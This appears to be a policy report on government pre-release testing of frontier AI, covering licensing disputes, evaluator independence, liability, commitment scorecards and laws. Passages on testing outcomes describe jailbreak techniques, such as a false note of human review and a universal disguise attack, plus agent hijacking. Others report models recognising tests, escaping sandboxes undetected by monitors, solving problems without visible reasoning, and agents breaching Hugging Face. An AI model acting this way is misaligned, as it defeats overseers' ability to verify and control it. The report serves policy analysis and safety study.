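Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licensing regime, but that together the steps created one in practice. After the block on Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to agree when officials asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open one. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

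In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still called the system "de facto" licensing. By then, the government had not said whether the unpublished framework barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Critics on the right made similar complaints. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic" and warned of the danger to "politically unfavored actors", according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a licence. David Sacks, who had reportedly warned in May of de facto licensing, wrote that the country was departing from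 Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

OpenAI objected more mildly. It complied with the Trump administration's request to limit the release of its next model, but said that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said this was the first time the American government had asked a company in advance to restrict a model's launch.

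The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, describes the order more favourably. It argues that developers had already begun giving trusted defenders early access, through schemes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and that the order gave this practice a formal, voluntary framework. This fairly describes the order's text, but it doesn't account for the pressure on OpenAI or the block on Anthropic.

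Conner's description fits the events of June and early July well. Officials decided when two companies could release their best models to the public, and Lutnick wrote of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop. In one respect the companies were worse off than ordinary licence applicants, who can usually read the standard they must meet and appeal a refusal. The evidence for Conner's description is weaker since then, because both developers released stronger models in the autumn and no comparable block has become public.

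The fear of licensing comes mainly from how the American government has behaved. UK AISI has tested models since 2023 without acquiring the power to approve them. Developers would have less to fear if the government published its standard, had to make any objection in writing by a set deadline, and let the company appeal to a court. If the deadline passed without an objection, the company could release the model.

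### Who chooses the trusted partners?

Under the executive order, the developer and the government choose together which "trusted partners" get a covered model before everyone else. It is unclear who makes the final decision. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about its GPT-5.6 partners' participation, whereas Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved the partners. The government clearly decided in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 only for organisations that officials had approved. Before the block, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Anthropic's own invitation-only programme.

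A developer may lose customers if officials reject the partners it wants, and foreign partners are especially likely to be rejected. At the end of June, Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5 only for some American organisations and was still negotiating access for the rest, including those abroad.

The choice of partners also affects competition. Critics quoted by Nolan warned that the US government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Conner gives a hypothetical case where the Republican National Committee gets an advanced model before an election and the Democratic National Committee does not. Conner cites no actual favouritism, but outsiders can't check for it because the government has refused to release records that name the partners.

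An evaluator can test a model without choosing its first customers, so this worry is about the American framework rather than testing itself. But if a model is too dangerous for immediate general release, someone has to decide who gets it first, and a developer's choice is not necessarily fairer than the government's. The government could publish its conditions for partners and let the developer choose among the partners that qualify. It could also explain each rejection in writing, and partners' names could become public after general release, unless a partner had a security reason to stay anonymous.

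### Political control of the evaluator

In November 2026 the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a similar report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISI. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

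Those two offices asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6, according to Axios. If the plan goes ahead, some of the people in charge of evaluating models will answer to officials who have already asked a developer to hold back a model. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

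Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Others argued that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but in a statement it pointed to Trump's new AI task force and a report on risks that he had commissioned.

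The White House had intervened before, removing the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites a Wall Street Journal report from 9 June that the White House was reining in the testing unit. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

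A company out of favour with the government has reason to fear that political pressure will make its results look worse, and the public has reason to fear that officials will soften a bad result for a company they like. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports, so a change would be hard to detect. Independence from developers matters too, since Anthropic's rivals might reasonably have objected to a former Anthropic researcher overseeing tests of their models.

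An evaluator can be close to political leaders and still be credible. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer treats these ties as a source of influence for the institute. The American centre's problem is that the White House can remove its director within days and halt its publications, and no statute sets out its role. Congress could write the centre's duties into law and give its director a fixed term. It could also require the centre to publish its methods first and its main findings once a model is on sale, and to let the developer reply.

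### When two governments disagree

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. Earlier press reports said Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also kept from the institute before launch, so it is doubtful that this was the first such case for a major model, as the Financial Times claimed according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The decision alarmed British officials, who feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

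On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had now reversed that position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, added that neither company nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented. The request would explain Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 better than a general preference for dealing with one government, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

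A developer in this position may anger a government that has already taken two of Anthropic's models off the market if it shares its model, but it loses a productive tester if it doesn't. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the published record suggests that British tests catch problems a developer would want to fix before release.

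Some friction is likely whenever more than one government tests the same model, but this administration chose to ask that a model be kept from an ally. The two governments could agree in writing that both may test during the same window without sharing their classified questions. Their institutes already have an agreement to share research and testing. A written guarantee would also give developers more certainty than a reported policy change, which officials could reverse just as quietly.

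### Can a warning make a developer liable?

Suppose an evaluator tells a developer a week before launch that a certain technique gets past the model's safeguards against hacking. The developer releases the model anyway, and a criminal uses the technique to shut down a hospital's computers. To win a negligence suit, the hospital has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The developer will probably argue that the criminal caused it. American courts are more likely to accept that argument if the crime was unforeseeable, and the evaluator's warning makes this crime look foreseeable.

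The warning could also increase the damages. Many states allow punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a known danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after a Ford Pinto caught fire in a rear-end collision. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness in the fuel system.

A developer might have to hand over a test report in a lawsuit even if the report is confidential. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to let a company withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured worker who was suing it. A judge can limit who sees a sensitive document, but the plaintiff's lawyers would probably get to read it.

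Refusing the test also carries legal risk. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. If courts took the same approach to AI, a developer that declined a test its rivals accepted would have to explain why. Developers' own safety tests already produce written warnings, so an outside test adds legal risk mainly when it finds something the company missed.

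The developer's response to the warning matters most. Prompt repairs are evidence of reasonable care, while ignoring the report would look reckless. The case of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is less clear. The company updated its safeguards after UK AISI jailbroke the model, but the institute could not verify the final version. In a lawsuit, OpenAI could point to the repairs and the other side to the lack of verification.

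There is little sign that fear of liability has deterred anyone from testing. Developers have not publicly given it as a reason for hesitating, and some publish warnings about their own models. OpenAI disclosed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, and Anthropic wrote that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks in the future. A company that considered every written warning a legal risk would be unlikely to publish such statements. Still, a developer that avoided a test on its lawyers' advice would have no reason to say so.

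Unlike the other worries, this one applies to all testing, whether public or private, voluntary or compulsory. Congress has dealt with a similar problem in transport safety by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs can prove the same facts with other evidence. A similar rule for AI test reports would reduce the legal risk of accepting a test. It should not give developers immunity for releasing a model they know to be dangerous, because immunity would give them less reason to fix the problems evaluators find.

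## What has voluntary testing delivered, and were the promises kept?

The weight the objections deserve depends partly on how much good testing does. Outside testers have found weaknesses that developers missed, and developers have fixed several of them before release or soon after. But no developer has publicly said that it cancelled a release because of a test under a voluntary agreement. Companies have also kept their wider safety promises unevenly.

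### Flaws that testers found and developers fixed

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of what the American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, had found in their systems. Anthropic's account covers the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The institutes attacked several versions of these classifiers before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. They found that a false note in a prompt, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the request, could get past an early version, and Anthropic fixed the weakness.

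The institutes also developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole family of attacks rather than just that technique. The work took months because the institutes attacked new versions as Anthropic built them.

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. This was about two months before the launch of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and three months before GPT-5. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company made engineering fixes and trained its classifiers further. The work continued after both launches, so some of the fixes probably came later.

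CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had learned about the system's design before launch but attacked the product afterwards, so the released product contained the flaws.

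UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also led to repairs, though the institute could not confirm that they worked. Most of the detail about the 2025 cases comes from the companies, which have good reason to publicise flaws they have already fixed. But OpenAI's admission that its engineers had misjudged a flaw is unflattering, and it is good evidence that outsiders add something to a developer's own checks.

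The overall effect of testing on safeguards is harder to determine. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their models, but it gives no specific example. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Developers were also working on safeguards by themselves, so testing accounts for only part of the improvement. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some technique.

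### What governments learned about the models

A test can be useful even if nobody fixes anything afterwards, because officials learn what a model can do. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders had reason to wonder whether the company's warnings about the model's hacking ability were partly marketing. UK AISI tested the model and reported that month that it was the first to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, the same exercise the institute used for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

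The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended network. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, compiled the public evidence and concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

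UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 the same exercise, so readers could compare two rivals' models without relying on either company's benchmarks. Developers can't easily make this comparison themselves, since rivals wouldn't give each other their unreleased models.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These totals don't show how many tests took place before release, found a serious flaw or led a developer to change anything.

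### Short access and company control over results

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes in unusual detail the conditions outside evaluators work under. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, grades AI companies twice a year. The July 2026 edition draws on public documents and a survey of the companies. The table covers outside tests of four models.

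| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access given | Who controls publication | When the tests ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Two to three weeks | A version without safeguards | Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results | After broad use inside the company |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two to three weeks | Safety filters switched off | Google DeepMind writes the summary | Not stated |
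| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | A pre-release version with its full reasoning text | Evaluators can publish after Anthropic's review | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not stated | A version without safeguards | Not stated | Before broad use inside the company |

Even the longest windows in the table are no more than three weeks, which Charnock and colleagues consider too short for evaluators to design new tests. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also limited how many queries evaluators could send, though the limits were higher than those for ordinary customers. The access was better in depth than in length, since three of the four developers supplied a model with its safeguards removed or its filters off.

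Meta was the only major American developer without a government testing agreement in June, yet it had hired several private evaluators and finished their tests before most of its staff used the model. The other five companies in the index disclosed little or nothing. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned no outside tests before release. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of such tests by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and xAI's safety document for Grok 4.1 did not specify any.

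Developers also influence what the public learns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make the final decision about what goes into their own safety documents. Evaluators share some responsibility for what goes unpublished. OpenAI told the institute that CAISI and UK AISI sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can influence the timing and scope of an assessment, and that outsiders often can't tell whether someone has softened or withheld a bad result.

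METR staff reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that deals with models acting against their instructions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions. METR's study of research speed a few weeks later was heavily redacted, which suggests that Anthropic objected to particular details and not to criticism in general. METR expected different terms for future work because Anthropic had since announced a new policy on outside evaluators.

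Neither institute can hold back a model if a test goes badly. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 came closest to an exception. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the American government asked for the limited launch to allow time to assess the model. But this was a political request that OpenAI could in principle have refused.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test than in ordinary use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examines this problem, drawing on the institute's pre-deployment testing. In one alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that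 evaluators were reading it.

Anthropic's own figures come closer to showing how often a model acts differently because it suspects a test, rather than just considering the possibility. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal signals, and a separate AI model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. This is a serious gap because the 43% could reflect many small adjustments or a misleading safety result.

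UK AISI also found that evaluators may learn less from reading a model's reasoning than they once could. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. In another experiment, the institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the refusals, that is about 16% of all runs.

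These problems affect some test results more than others. If a tester gets a model to explain how to attack a network, the flaw is real even if the model detected the test. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved better than usual during the test or hidden part of its reasoning. UK AISI's jailbreak findings are therefore more reliable than a finding that a model shows no sign of working against its users.

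### Danger before the release date

Pre-deployment testing is usually meant to finish before a model's public release, but the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks or months by then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three risks in that period: thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, and the model could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research. Testing a car just before it goes on sale works because a car in the factory endangers few people, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company.

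OpenAI's answers to the survey show that this is a practical problem, since outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended only after broad internal use had begun. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents evaluating an unreleased model also breached Hugging Face, the kind of harm that a test timed for the public launch can come too late to prevent.

METR recommends testing a model for dangerous abilities before the developer uses it widely inside the company, along with better security, internal monitoring and disclosure of how the developer manages these risks. It still thinks testing before release is probably necessary. Earlier testing would strengthen the confidentiality objection, because evaluators would see models months before rivals knew about them. But it would delay sales less, since the tests could run while the developer was still finishing the product.

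### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Developers promised more than testing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company let outsiders attack its models. Two researchers answered each question separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

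The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 testing agreements. They were also the only two whose testing covered all the risks named in the commitments.

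A low score means that a company published too little evidence that it kept its commitments, which does not prove that it broke them. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any evidence. Some signatories also made commitments that suited them badly, such as promising to protect model weights when they mostly do not build models. The scores can also be too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no products that generate them.

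Other promises, such as those to advance privacy and protect children, were too vague for anyone to tell whether companies had kept them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had already reported gaps in the companies' record. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were still a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation.

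### Which Seoul promises were broken?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company made at least one promise that anyone could check, which was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain which risks the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them.

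Several companies missed the deadline. METR, which keeps a list of these frameworks, counted twelve companies with one in late 2025, which left eight signatories without. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, noted that xAI had published only a draft in February and missed its own May deadline for a final version. xAI published that version in August. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, which had signed under its former name, Zhipu, still had no framework, and it urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. These are broken promises, since the duty and the date were both clear.

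The Seoul text is much looser on outside testing. It tells companies to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a company could decide that none was appropriate and still claim to have complied. It also lets companies withhold information from the public if disclosure would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. The promise thus already allows for the confidentiality objection, and each company decides when the exception applies.

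### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card, the document in which the company reports its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had tested the model's safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card in mid-April. Critics complained that it contained too little information about tests for dangerous abilities.

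The British lawmakers who wrote to Google in August accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Google told Time that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that UK AISI and other outside testers put its models, including Gemini 2.5, through rigorous safety checks. This does not answer the main complaint, because according to Time, UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 only after its release.

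In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report, including safety tests, for every significant new public release. The public could already use the experimental version in March, so most people would say that Google had released it then. The commitment set no deadline, though, and the fairest reading is that Google kept it about three weeks late. Google's Seoul commitment on outside evaluation was worded too loosely for anyone to show that Google had broken it. The "experimental" label shows why the lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment.

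Confidentiality does not explain the delay well. Google voluntarily published the card a few weeks after the launch, so it can't have considered the contents too sensitive to release. A rush to launch the model and a tendency to leave the paperwork for later explain the delay better.

### The latest grades and the retreat from pausing

For the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In risk assessment, the area that includes outside testing, the top three companies each received a C+.

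Existential safety, which covers companies' plans for extreme risks from future AI, was the weakest area across the industry. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for each weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Changing a pledge openly differs from secretly breaking it, but the public loses the same protection. A company can still slow down by choice, as Anthropic did when it delayed training for six weeks in November, though Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

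The grades depend heavily on who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and four companies did not answer the survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. The factual entries, such as how long evaluators had access, are more useful than the letter grades, but many of these entries rely on the companies' own answers.

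### Do the failures fit the objections?

The scores from Wang and colleagues only partly fit the idea that fear of losing secrets explains the companies' poor record. If it did, companies would have done worst on the duties that expose the most information.

| Duty under the 2023 commitments | Average score | Would keeping it expose secrets? | Likely reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 100% | Slightly | It doubles as advertising |
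| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Hardly | Low priority, or fear of embarrassment |
| Protect the weights | 17% | No, though describing the defences might help thieves | Little published evidence, and some companies with few weights to protect |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Yes | Secrecy, or no agreement yet under which to share it |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% | No | Low priority, and a vague promise |

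The confidentiality objection applies best to sharing information with governments. But companies did even worse at helping citizens understand AI, which reveals nothing confidential, and few rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws, although many software companies routinely do. Developers have their own interest in protecting model weights, so their low score there probably reflects not disclosing their security measures more than neglecting security.

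Concern about secrecy explains the differences between companies even less well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have some of the most valuable secrets in the industry, yet they ranked highest in both the White House study and the index. DeepSeek and Mistral let anyone download the weights of their main models, so they have much less to lose from a test, but the index found no public sign that either had arranged one before release. Secrecy is unlikely to be the reason. They may think testing before release is unnecessary because anyone can test the model later, or they may lack the staff.

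The competition objection is more convincing for the most demanding promise, which is to pause development. A company that stops while its rivals continue could lose far more than one that spends a few weeks on a test, and several developers have included their rivals' behaviour in the terms of their pause pledges. Competition explains much less about the failures to publish frameworks and model cards on time. Meeting those deadlines should barely slow a large company down, so low priority is the better explanation for most of the missed ones.

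The timing of the later testing agreements supports the same conclusion. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed a month after Mythos had made hacking Washington's top concern. By then their secrets were probably worth more and competition was no less intense, but the government was paying much closer attention.

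## What do existing laws and current bills require?

The European Union, China and three American states now legally require some of what developers once promised voluntarily. Most of these laws require companies to publish documents, and a few provide for outside audits. Neither is the same as government testing before release. For example, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan without trying to jailbreak a model.

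"Mandate" can therefore mean several burdens, and a developer might accept one and oppose another. The table compares each law and the three main bills before Congress in early December 2026 on four questions.

| Law or bill | Must outsiders test or audit? | Before or after release? | How are secrets protected? | Who is exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not routinely, but the European Commission can evaluate a model | Developers evaluate before and after; release does not wait for the Commission | Confidentiality duty under Article 78 | Models without "systemic risk" |
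| Safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice | Yes, with two exceptions | Before release, with some access afterwards | Published summaries can omit sensitive commercial information | Companies that have not signed it |
| California's SB 53 | No, but developers must disclose how far they used outsiders | Report due by the day of release | Redaction, with a stated reason | Developers with revenue of $500 million a year or less, from most duties |
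| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Published safety framework; incident reports afterwards | Redaction | Developers with revenue of $500 million a year or less |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes, a yearly audit from 2028 | On a yearly cycle | Broadly as in California | Smaller developers |
| China's rules on generative AI | Yes, a security assessment and a filing with the regulator | Before public launch | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential | Services not offered to the public in mainland China |
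| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, audits or assessments by private organisations | Yearly or six-monthly | Redaction, secure review and a FOIA exemption | Developers below revenue and spending thresholds |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, by private organisations | Before release, which needs approval | The Trade Secrets Act would not bind private evaluators, so contracts or new rules would have to | Less advanced models |
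| SAFE AI draft | Yes, by government evaluators | Before internal use or release | The Trade Secrets Act would bind federal evaluators | Models short of the frontier |

California would let a large developer launch a finished model immediately if it published a report stating how far outsiders had been involved, and it could probably report that they had not been involved at all. A developer that had signed the EU's code would normally need an outside evaluation first. A developer would have to wait for the regulator in China and for approval under the MONITOR Act.

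### The EU's law and its code

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can do the evaluation itself; the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing".

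The requirement for outside evaluation is in the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators examine a model's systemic risks before launch, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. This should exempt minor upgrades, but not a model with much stronger hacking ability. The second applies when the developer has searched early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

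The code also protects the evaluators' secrets. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluators' permission.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It still has to obey the EU AI Act, but it can try to show by other means that its own evaluations are good enough. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, but that chapter commits it to outside evaluation.

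The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

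These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Act lets the Commission fine general-purpose model developers only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Three American states

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these laws requires a developer to show a model to a government evaluator before release.

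California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report for each new model that summarises the risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

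A large developer that skipped outside testing would therefore have to disclose that publicly. This puts some pressure on developers, but only if people read the report and care about the omission. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law and has the same revenue threshold, but its deadline for reporting a safety incident is shorter, at 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

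Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it was the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

The federal government may get audits sooner without a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced in October, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The White House accord already called for an external auditor but is not binding, so it is unclear what happens to a company that misses the deadline.

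### China's check before launch

Of the laws in force, China's comes closest to requiring government testing before release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, these services include most public chatbots.

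A 2024 technical standard sets out what the assessment involves. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. When assessors sample the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. On a separate set of questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of the requests it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it.

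Officials then test models too. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator was putting questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months.

Much of this testing concerns political content rather than the dangers that CAISI and UK AISI look for. The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values". A Chinese model can pass without anyone testing whether it could attack a corporate network. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover research, internal use or products sold only abroad.

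### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) sorts developers by size. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" one has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

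A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee could not depend on the result.

A very large developer would also need continuing assessment by an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. Unlike a compliance audit, this assessment would judge whether the framework was good enough. The organization would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to reply with its plans, and the organization would then have a week to say whether they were adequate.

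The bill's standard for "adequate" is loose enough that two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a model meets it. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

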